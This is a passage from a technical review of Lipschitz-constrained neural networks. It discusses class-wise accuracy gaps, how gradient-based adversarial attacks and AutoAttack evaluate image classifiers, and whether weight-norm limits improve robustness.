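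A small calculation shows how this can shift predictions towards one class. It uses two equally common classes of points on a line. The compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier's logit gap is a linear function of position. Its slope is its Lipschitz constant, and it crosses zero at the boundary between the classes.

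Without a limit on the slope, minimizing cross-entropy gives a slope of about 1.8 and a boundary at about −0.46. Points far on the correct side have little influence on the boundary, so the points of the spread-out class that lie closest to the compact class push the boundary towards it. The compact class receives about 52% of the predictions. When the slope is limited to 0.17, all points have almost equal influence. The boundary moves to nearly 0, midway between the two centres, and the compact class receives 57% of the predictions.

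This mechanism would favour the same classes in every run, so it could explain a shared preference such as the one for chimpanzees, but not the large variation between runs. It is unknown whether chimpanzee images are unusually compact. The 25 constrained models all have the same pair of limits, so it is also unclear which limit is responsible. Training some networks with only the Lipschitz limit and others with only the distance limit would separate the two effects.

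### Class-wise gaps in adversarially trained networks

There is much more evidence on how accuracy differs between classes in networks made robust by other means. The most common is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of the training images. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR10. The adversarially trained ResNet18 classified 93% of automobiles correctly but only 65% of cats. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03), these figures fell to 67% and 17%.

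With ordinary training, the network mislabelled 1.8% of automobiles and 11.3% of cats, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. Adversarial training roughly tripled the gap to 28 points, but the error rate for cats fell from about six times that for automobiles to about five times. Xu and colleagues describe the ordinary network's classes as performing similarly, but the classes it was weakest on were the ones that adversarial training harmed most.

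To show that the shift is more than a side effect of lower overall accuracy, they analysed a compact and a spread-out class like those in the calculation above. An attacker who can move every point by 1 towards the other class in effect moves the centres from −2 and 2 to −1 and 1. The boundary that minimizes errors then moves from −0.34 to 0.24. On unattacked points, this lowers the compact class's error from 4.8% to 1.3% and raises the spread-out class's error from 12.1% to 18.9%. The compact class's share of predictions also rises, from 54% to 59%. In this example, at least, training for robustness produces the same kind of bias that Graf and colleagues measured.

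*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across datasets, architectures and training schedules, and attributed them partly to classes sharing similar features. More recent measurements agree on which classes are vulnerable. In the CIFAR10 experiments of *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), cats and deer were the easiest to attack. The paper's training method improved results for both, but slightly worsened them for some of the stronger classes.

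Accuracy gaps between classes can be very large on CIFAR-100. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet18 adversarially and measured 55% accuracy overall but 19% for the worst class. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the figures were 23% and 1%. Chance explains only part of these gaps. With 100 test images per class, the lowest figures would be about 42% and 12% if all classes were equally easy.

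The same paper proves an upper bound on the worst class's error. One term measures the confusion between classes on attacked training images. Another grows with the product of the layers' largest singular values and shrinks as the required margin grows. A Lipschitz limit reduces the product, but it also reduces the margins and can leave more confusion on the training set, so it could help or hurt the worst class. The bound doesn't apply to CIFAR-100, because it requires more than 800 training images per class when there are 100 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 500.

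*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR10 models, using a score based on how confidently a model prefers the correct class. Rescaling the logits changes this score without changing any prediction, so it is safer to read it as an index of robustness. The paper instead treats it as a guaranteed lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other 4. Because this pattern held across different training methods, Shah and colleagues attribute it to the images themselves, such as the resemblance between cats and dogs.

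They also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, but this depends on how one measures the gap. In one of the lowest-scoring models, the best class scored 0.16 and the worst 0.05. In the highest-scoring model, the best scored 0.65 and the worst 0.34. The difference nearly tripled, but the ratio of best to worst fell from more than three to about two. The worst class of the stronger model also scored higher than the best class of the weaker one.

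### Class-wise gaps in certified accuracy

Attacks give only an upper estimate of robustness, since a better attack might succeed where the others failed. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly classified images that come with a guarantee of robustness. The available class-wise figures for certified accuracy come from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Its guarantee holds with high probability and does not require a Lipschitz limit on the network's layers.

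Smoothing can itself disadvantage some classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that it shrinks the classifier's decision regions, the sets of inputs that receive each label, and that this makes accuracy uneven across classes. Adding noise during training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR10 with little noise, accuracy ranged from 67% for the worst class to 92% for the best. In a less favourable setting, the smoothed classifier recognized 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

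*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the certified accuracy of the worst class directly. For a standard smoothed network on CIFAR10, 60% of all test images had a certified radius of at least 0.25, compared with 32% in the worst class. At a radius of 0.5, this fell to 43% overall and 20% in the worst class. Extra training aimed at the most serious confusions between classes raised the worst class from 32% to 42% at a radius of 0.25 and left the overall figure at 60%. That gain is only five images, because each class had 50 test images.

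No comparable class-wise measurements of certified accuracy or accuracy under attack appear to exist for Lipschitz-constrained networks. Certified accuracy would take little compute to measure because, as Brau and colleagues note, a network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an image in a single pass. The constant is the same for every image, so any difference in certified radius between classes comes entirely from their logit gaps. Classes that resemble others would probably have the smallest gaps, and therefore the smallest certified radii, even for images the network classifies correctly.

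## Which attacks do constrained networks resist better?

Graf and colleagues also attacked the 50 CIFAR-100 models whose class biases they had compared. They chose 1,024 test images that all 50 models classify correctly and altered them in nine ways with Foolbox, a software package for testing robustness. For each model, they plotted the share of images it still classified correctly as the changes grew.

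| Alteration | How it changes the image | Which models did better? |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the gradient, changing each pixel value by the same amount | Constrained |
| FGM | One step along the gradient, of a set Euclidean length | Constrained |
| $\ell_\infty$-PGD | Many small gradient steps, with a limit on the change in each pixel value | Constrained |
| $\ell_2$-PGD | Many small gradient steps, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change | Constrained |
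| DeepFool | Repeated moves to the nearest estimated class boundary | Neither |
| Contrast reduction | Moves all pixel values towards mid-grey | Neither |
| Gaussian blur | Averages neighbouring pixels | Neither |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random values from a bell curve, scaled to a set Euclidean length | Unconstrained |
| Uniform noise | Adds random values from a fixed interval, scaled in the same way | Unconstrained |

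The published results are curves, so they show which kind of model did better but not exactly by how much. With 25 models of each kind, one lucky training run cannot explain the differences. The constrained models showed no advantage against DeepFool, which is puzzling because DeepFool, like FGM and $\ell_2$-PGD, uses gradients to look for changes of small Euclidean length.

### How the gradient attacks work

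Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes this gradient once and then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The fast gradient method (FGM) instead moves the image along the gradient, by a Euclidean distance equal to the budget. If the gradient for two pixel values is $(3,-4)$ and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes them by $(0.1,-0.1)$ and FGM by $(0.06,-0.08)$.

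A single step works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same along that step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point, much as Graf and colleagues did with weights during training. By default, Foolbox's $\ell_2$ version starts from a random point within the budget and takes 50 steps, with a step size of 1/40 of the budget.

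DeepFool has no budget. It looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Near the current image, it treats the logits as linear functions, so the boundary with each rival class $j$ becomes a flat surface at a distance of

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla (z_y - z_j)\|_2},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the current class. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these surfaces, recalculates, and continues until the class changes. Suppose the current class leads class A by 1 with a gradient of length 2, and class B by 3 with a gradient of length 10. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool heads for B even though A is the runner-up. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change either distance.

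### Why the disagreement matters

All these attacks change an image to move it across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. If that boundary is further from the image in the constrained models, any attack that reliably finds the shortest route to it should need a larger change. The constrained models should therefore resist DeepFool better too.

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. If FGM fools a model with a change of length 0.6 and DeepFool with one of 0.4, the boundary is at most 0.4 away. The results could therefore mean that the distances are the same for constrained and unconstrained models, and that FGM and PGD make larger changes than necessary on the constrained ones. The distances could also differ, in which case DeepFool may have failed to reveal the difference.

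The agreement among the other four attacks is weaker evidence than it looks because all four normally follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Anything that makes this gradient misleading affects all of them.

### The scale of the logits

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how the size of the logits can make such attacks fail. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

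$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

The first term lowers the correct class's logit, and the other terms raise the other classes' logits. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. The computer may round it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

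In one CIFAR10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. Accuracy on the full test set was 80% under a cross-entropy attack and 41% under an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Saturated gradients are more likely to affect the unconstrained models. Their logit gaps are probably much larger, judging by the margins of 23.4 and 1.0 in the capacity calculation. With a gap of 23.4, the runner-up's probability is at most about $7\cdot10^{-11}$. If it is the only serious rival, single-precision arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient term that lowers the correct class's logit then disappears, which distorts the direction of the attack's first step. This would make the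 unconstrained models look more robust than they are. Correcting for it would increase the constrained models' advantage, so saturated gradients can't explain that advantage.

Small logits could bias the comparison the other way. This follows from the same formula, although Croce and Hein do not discuss it. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 and the other 98 classes by 2. The runner-up then has less than 3% of the probability assigned to the incorrect classes, so the attack mostly lowers the correct class's logit instead of moving toward the nearest boundary. If we multiply all the logits by 23.4, the runner-up has practically all of that probability, and the attack moves directly toward the boundary with the runner-up.

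In these models the final layer's weight vectors point to the corners of a simplex. If an attacker could move the features feeding that layer equally easily in every direction, an attack that only lowers the correct class's logit would have to move them about 1.4 times as far as one that aims at the runner-up. This would make constrained models look more robust to FGSM, FGM and PGD but not to DeepFool, which considers each rival class separately. This explanation fits the observed pattern well, but the curves don't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

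### Attack settings and the choice of images

Graf and colleagues do not report the number or size of the attack steps. Too few steps or steps of the wrong size make any model look more robust, and the comparison then favours whichever kind of model is harder to attack with those settings.

Foolbox's version of DeepFool is also a weak attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. A score of 100% means the attack matched this best result on every image. On CIFAR10 with a Euclidean budget, Foolbox's DeepFool scored 40.6%, among the five worst, and FGM scored 37.9%. The best attacks scored 92.9%. Four of the five target models had special defences, so the scores might differ for ordinary networks.

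DeepFool is weak partly because its route to the boundary may be longer than necessary. The shortest route to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (2023) points out that DeepFool's convergence result guarantees, under certain conditions, that it reaches the boundary, but not that it does so at a right angle. DeepFool would exaggerate the constrained models' robustness if the extra distance were greater on them, and could hide a real advantage of theirs if it were greater on the unconstrained models.

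By default, Foolbox's DeepFool attack also considers only the ten most likely classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the nearest decision boundary might belong to a class that the attack ignores. This seems more likely when the logits are close together, as they probably are in the constrained models. It would make those models look more robust to DeepFool than they are.

The choice of images also makes both kinds of model look more robust than they would on a random sample. All 50 models classify the 1,024 images correctly, which gives every model the same starting point but favours images far from any decision boundary. Each model classifies about 4,600 to 4,800 test images correctly, so more than three quarters of those are left out.

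The choice of images could also favour the constrained models. Their predictions varied more between training runs in the class-bias comparison, so an image that all 25 of them classify correctly may be especially easy for them. However, every attack used the same images, so easier images should also raise the constrained models' results under DeepFool. This effect therefore does not readily explain why the constrained models have an advantage under only some of the attacks.

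A real but small gain in robustness remains possible. It would be unsurprising, because the bound on amplification fell by far more than the margin did, although a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the boundary moved. A real gain would shift the results of all accurate attacks in the same direction. It could be absent from DeepFool's results only if it were small compared with DeepFool's errors, or if those errors differed between constrained and unconstrained networks.

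The equal results for contrast reduction are weak evidence for or against any of these explanations. The networks have no bias terms, and their ReLU and max-pooling layers preserve scaling, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number and leaves the prediction unchanged. If the input pixel values were centred near mid-grey, as is common, reducing the contrast is almost the same as multiplying the input by a positive number. Neither kind of model would then change many predictions until the image was nearly uniform.

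### A stronger test

Croce and Hein's remedy for unreliable tests is AutoAttack, whose four attacks need no tuning. Two of them are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

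where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 6, 5 and 2, with the first class correct, the value is $-1/4$. For 600, 500 and 200 it is still $-1/4$, so the scale of the logits makes no difference. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine rival classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the resulting scores, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Against one defence that used a discontinuous network, the cross-entropy attack left 40% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 20%.

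Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models with deterministic predictions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Choosing the right loss for the attack was often decisive under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, but made little difference for the six models trained to resist Euclidean attacks.

Cinà and colleagues, however, found a large difference between two implementations of self-adjusting PGD on ImageNet. With a Euclidean budget, the original scored 36.2% and the other scored 95.9%. They noted that the original used cross-entropy loss and the other used the difference of logits ratio, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the loss.

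AutoAttack has become a common standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to assess more than 120 defences, and Jin, Wu and colleagues still used it in 2025 for the class-wise measurements in the previous section. The 2022 paper proposes a successor, AutoAE, which assembles a set of attacks automatically instead of using a fixed set. No single attack in AttackBench found the smallest perturbation on every image, which supports combining several. DDN, which adjusts a perturbation's direction and length separately, was one of the two best attacks for Euclidean budgets on CIFAR10.

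A decisive experiment would run AutoAttack and DDN on both kinds of model at a range of budgets and record the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. It should test a random sample of the images that each model classifies correctly, as well as the images that all the models classify correctly. Graf and colleagues released code that can train the models. If fooling the constrained models takes larger perturbations under the strongest attack on each image, the gain is probably real and DeepFool failed to detect it. If the smallest perturbations are the same size for both kinds of model, their decision boundaries are probably equally far from the images.

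A check that takes less compute is to repeat the original PGD attack after multiplying the constrained models' logits by about 20, which does not change their decision boundaries. If the constrained models then lose their advantage, that advantage came from the scale of their logits.

### Random noise

The constrained models did worse on both kinds of noise, which surprised Graf and colleagues. Gradient masking cannot be the cause, because generating noise involves no search and no gradient. The result is still consistent with a gain against attacks because, as Brau and colleagues note, adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

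The reason is that images have 3,072 pixel values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Noise of length $r$ therefore typically moves the image only about $r/\sqrt{3072}\approx r/55$ towards or away from a given boundary. An attack can move the image directly towards the nearest boundary, but the effect of noise depends on how much of the surrounding space belongs to other classes.

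A model can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Suppose one model has a single flat boundary 0.1 from an image, and another has 20 boundaries, each 0.14 away, in directions perpendicular to one another. An attacker needs a 40% larger change to fool the second model. But noise of length 5.6, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1 per pixel value, changes the first model's prediction about 16% of the time and the second's about 82% of the time.

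Constrained models may resemble the second case. If their logits are close together, many of the 99 rival classes could have boundaries at similar distances. This is a hypothesis, since Graf and colleagues measured neither the number of nearby boundaries nor their distances.

The Lipschitz limit could also affect resistance to random noise more directly, because it caps only a layer's largest singular value, while the average amplification of noise depends on the root mean square of all of them. In the earlier example of orthogonal projection, a limit of 0.8 changed singular values of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. This halves the worst-case amplification but reduces the average amplification of noise by only about 35%, from 1.06 to 0.69. If the logit gap also halves, then relative to the gap, the worst case is unchanged and the noise is about 31% larger.

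Class bias is another possible explanation. Noise may weaken the features that distinguish classes, so that the model predicts the classes it is already biased towards. The constrained models are more strongly biased, so noise could make them misclassify more images.

The finding comes from one architecture, one dataset and one pair of limits, so it needs replication before anyone treats it as a general property of constrained networks. A replication could also help distinguish between the explanations. Class bias is the likely cause if noisy images mostly receive labels the model already favours, but nearby boundaries are more likely if the wrong labels are spread over many classes. Measuring each layer's singular values, and how much noise each layer passes on relative to the logit gap, would test the effect of the Lipschitz limit.

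## What have other experiments found about weight norms and attacks?

Since 2017, other researchers have attacked several kinds of constrained classifiers and object detectors, and most found that these lose accuracy more slowly than unconstrained ones as the attack gets stronger. However, strong penalties on layer norms have made some networks easier to attack, and networks made robust by adversarial training often have large norms.

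### Parseval networks and equilibrium networks

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that limiting each layer's largest singular value might help against attacks, but they did not test it. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) tested a related method. After each training update, it changes every singular value $\sigma$ of a layer to $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$, for a small positive $\beta$. This shrinks values above 1 and raises values below 1, whereas the projection used by Graf and colleagues only lowers values that are too large. A Parseval network also replaces the sum at each shortcut with a weighted average. If the shortcut and the branch both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does their average, and the network's bound no longer grows with depth.

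The experiments used wide residual networks with 28 layers. The unconstrained networks had weight decay, batch normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The table gives accuracy in percent under FGSM, the single-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the Euclidean length of the image.

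| Dataset and training | Network | No attack | 1/316 | 1/100 | 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | Unconstrained | 95.6 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | Unconstrained | 79.7 | 65.8 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | Parseval | 80.7 | 72.4 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Unconstrained | 79.2 | 67.1 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
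| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Parseval | 80.2 | 73.4 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

With ordinary training, the Parseval networks did better than the unconstrained ones at every attack size, by up to 11 percentage points. The limits on individual layers do not explain all of this gain, because a version that kept those limits but added its shortcuts in the usual way did worse than the unconstrained network at the largest attack size (61.4% against 67.2% on CIFAR10). The attack is weak, and a many-step attack could have narrowed or widened the gaps.

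Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, constrained a different kind of network. An equilibrium network has a single layer that feeds into itself. For an input $x$, it looks for internal values $z$ that satisfy

$$z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and computes the logits from $z$. Revay and colleagues express the weights through other parameters in such a way that any choice of those parameters keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. Training therefore needs no projection.

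They attacked their networks on MNIST handwritten digits with Foolbox's single-step Euclidean attack. The table compares networks with several Lipschitz limits to an unconstrained equilibrium network and a "monotone" one, whose weights guarantee a unique solution $z$ but have no preset Lipschitz limit. The second column gives the largest stretching factor that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least this large. The last three columns give error rates in percent.

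| Network | Largest stretch found | No attack | Attack of length 5 | Attack of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 239 | 2.1 | 48.8 | 77.9 |
| Monotone | 7.8 | 2.0 | 55.8 | 88.6 |
| Limit of 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 46.4 | 95.4 |
| Limit of 1 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 85.5 |
| Limit of 0.4 | 0.37 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 65.0 |
| Limit of 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 14.4 | 42.6 |

A limit of 1 cut the error under the smaller attack from 49% to 19% and barely changed the error on clean digits. Unlike most product bounds, the limits of 1 and below are close to the amount of stretching the search found.

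The larger attack is severe, since a length of 10 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels changes each by 0.36. Under it, the unconstrained network made fewer mistakes than those with limits of 5 and 1. It also did better than the monotone network under both attacks, although it can stretch some distances at least 30 times as much as the search found for the monotone one. This may be because a network's largest stretch occurs far from any digit, or because a single gradient step works poorly on the unconstrained network, whose gradient changes quickly along the step.

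On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, a convolutional version with a limit of 2 had a slightly higher error rate than a monotone network on clean images (22.8% vs. 19.5%), but a lower one under an attack of length 10 (56% vs. 72%).

### A newer classifier and some very large bounds

Newhouse and colleagues, whose constrained transformers were discussed earlier, also attacked two small fully connected networks on CIFAR10. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the baseline had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square length, which is a vector's Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, the Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435, and the baseline's bound is about 500 times the constrained network's under either measure.

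On 2,000 test images, the constrained network lost accuracy more slowly than the baseline as the attack's Euclidean budget grew. Its probability for the correct class was lower on clean images but fell gradually, while the baseline's dropped sharply. This agrees with the gradient-attack results of Graf and colleagues, and the models again had equal clean accuracy. However, the experiment compared only one pair of networks, which also differed in how they were trained. The constrained one used the Muon optimizer, and the baseline used AdamW with weight decay.

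The transformers offer no comparable evidence about attacks, and their bounds soon become too large to be useful. Several models with a limit of 8 on each weight matrix fall between the two larger models described earlier, which had bounds of 10 and $10^{264}$. They predicted between 34.8% and 36.5% of tokens correctly, depending on how Newhouse and colleagues enforced the limit, and had bounds between $10^{105}$ and $10^{134}$. Even a bound of $10^{105}$ would allow a tiny change to the input to alter every prediction. Such a model might still be robust, but the bound gives no reason to expect it.

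### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) constrained SSD, a widely used detector built from convolutional layers. They kept all the singular values of each convolution close to 1 and replaced ReLU and most of the pooling with operations that better preserve the gradient's length. They constrained the part that labels the boxes but not the part that computes their coordinates. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the output of each convolution, which improves performance on clean images but raises the Lipschitz constant.

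The score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100, where a box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The six attacks had Euclidean budgets, took 40 to 100 gradient steps each, and were designed to erase objects, invent them, mislabel them or shift their boxes. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs, KITTI contains street scenes, and LARD contains simulated views of runways. The ranges for LARD cover four of the six attacks.

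| Dataset and budget | Detector | No attack | Lowest to highest score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0 to 2.6 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0 to 40.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 to 52.0 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 to 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 to 76.4 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 to 16.0 |
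| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 to 34.8 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 to 47.7 |

On KITTI and LARD, LipSSD greatly improved robustness with little or no loss of performance on clean images. On Pascal VOC, it lost 22 points on clean images. Lébé and colleagues suggest that this dataset is harder to learn robustly and that larger models or pretrained constrained layers might help. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as the standard detector, but it runs just as fast once trained.

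The same design also worked on a second detector, FCOS. It raised the score on KITTI under an attack on the detector's labels from 35.1 to 69.0, but lowered the clean score from 78.7 to 74.7.

The budgets are small for images of this size. A Euclidean change of 3, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image, moves each value by about 1.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For KITTI's images, resized to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a budget of 1 allows only 0.14 of a step per value. All the scores are upper estimates of robustness. *LiST* notes that certified accuracy gives a lower estimate for a classifier, but Lébé and colleagues explain that guarantees are hard to obtain for detectors, partly because a detector filters and merges overlapping boxes after the network has run.

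One experiment suggests that LipSSD's robustness comes from the Lipschitz limit rather than from its new activation and pooling layers. Lébé and colleagues trained several copies of SLipSSD that differed only in the temperature of the classification loss, which controls how strongly training pushes the logits apart relative to the Lipschitz constant. Settings that tightened the effective constraint lowered the clean score and raised the score under attack. This held even for an attack on the box coordinates, although the temperature applies only to the labels.

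### Evidence that small norms do not help

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the problem of altered architectures by testing only methods that leave the network's design unchanged. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR10 with weight decay, a cap on the singular values, or one of two penalties on other matrix norms. They then attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, which is much stronger than the single-step attacks used in the earlier studies.

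With $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy was close to zero for every regularized network. At 1/255, capping the singular values gave these accuracies in percent:

| Network | No limit | Cap of 2.0 | Cap of 1.5 | Cap of 1.0 | Cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
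| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

VGG-11 became steadily less robust as the cap tightened. ResNet-18, the network most similar to the one Graf and colleagues used, gained six points at a cap of 1.5 and lost two at 0.5. Across all four methods and all four networks, the strictest setting always gave lower accuracy under attack than no regularization, while milder settings sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Most settings improved accuracy on clean images, but regularization did not reliably improve robustness.

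Liang and Huang also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, using three training methods. The robust networks had layer norms about as large as those of the ordinary networks or larger, and the difference was especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. The norm here is a layer's largest sum of absolute weights feeding one output, not its largest singular value. The result still shows that a network can be robust without small weights.

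They are equally sceptical of purpose-built constrained networks. They ran AutoAttack on an earlier network with orthogonal convolutions, which correctly classified 72.2% of clean CIFAR10 images but only 8.4% of those attacked at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network at the time reached 59.5% under attack. The comparison is fair as a test of robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but it puts the constrained network at a disadvantage because its Lipschitz constraint is based on Euclidean distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

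### How both sets of results can hold

A layer's norm is only indirectly related to the distance to a decision boundary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same, provided any biases are scaled to match. If both layers had a norm of 1, their norms are now 10 and 0.1. The product is still 1, but a penalty on the sum of the norms rises from 2 to 10.1. Rescaling the final layer, as in the earlier example, changes the network's Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction.

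Batch normalization makes layer norms even less informative about amplification. Halving a convolution's weights halves the typical spread of its outputs, but the normalization layer then divides by half as much, which cancels the change. The standard versions of ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX all contain batch normalization layers, while Liang and Huang's penalty covers only the convolutional and fully connected layers. If their networks kept the usual normalization, smaller weights need not have meant less amplification. Graf and colleagues removed normalization, as did Lébé and colleagues, so limiting the weights had a more direct effect in their networks.

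Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero, because the effects of large weights can cancel. For example, a network can make two copies of $1000x$ and output 1,000 times their difference, which is always zero.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust, because the constant measures its steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the data. Suppose every input is a number, at most −1 in one class and at least 1 in the other. A score that is −1 for inputs up to −0.01, rises linearly to 1 at 0.01, and then stays there has a constant of 100, but an attacker must still move any input by at least 1 to change its class. The score $x+0.9$ has a constant of only 1, but it crosses zero at −0.9, so a change of just over 0.1 misclassifies an input at −1.

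Liang and Huang prove a general version of this. If inputs from different classes are always more than twice the attack budget apart, there is a network that resists every attack within the budget and has an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They don't show that training finds such a network. They suggest that strict norm limits may even push training towards worse solutions, in which the network becomes steeper near the data to stay accurate.

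An attack's success therefore depends on the slope near the image, relative to the logit gap there. Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER that estimates this slope from gradients at random points around the image. The slope should be measured as the Euclidean length of the gradient for a Euclidean attack, and as the sum of the gradient's absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For an image with 3,072 values, a gradient of Euclidean length 1 can have absolute values that sum to anywhere between 1 and 55, so two networks with equal Euclidean slopes can differ greatly under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. This may help explain why Liang and Huang saw so little benefit, although the Parseval networks did gain under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

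Measurements near the data fit this account. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant within a small region around an input, and compares a normally trained network with one trained to be robust. The robust network had smaller local bounds at every radius, and attacks of the same size succeeded against it less often. However, two networks are too few to establish a general correlation.

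*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* controls the local slope directly by adding random noise to each training image and penalizing the network if its internal features change too much in response. Combined with a prototype-based classifier, this method kept 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.20, while models without the penalty failed almost completely. The penalty covers only the sampled noise, so it gives no guarantee for the directions an attacker might choose.

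### Do Lipschitz limits add anything to adversarial training?

Adversarial training does not directly require small weight norms, and on its own it is usually a stronger defence than constraining them. The Parseval experiments were an early test of combining the two. On CIFAR-100, adding the constraint to adversarial training raised accuracy by six points under the smallest attack but lowered it by twelve under the largest. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by about one point under the smallest attack and made almost no difference under the larger ones.

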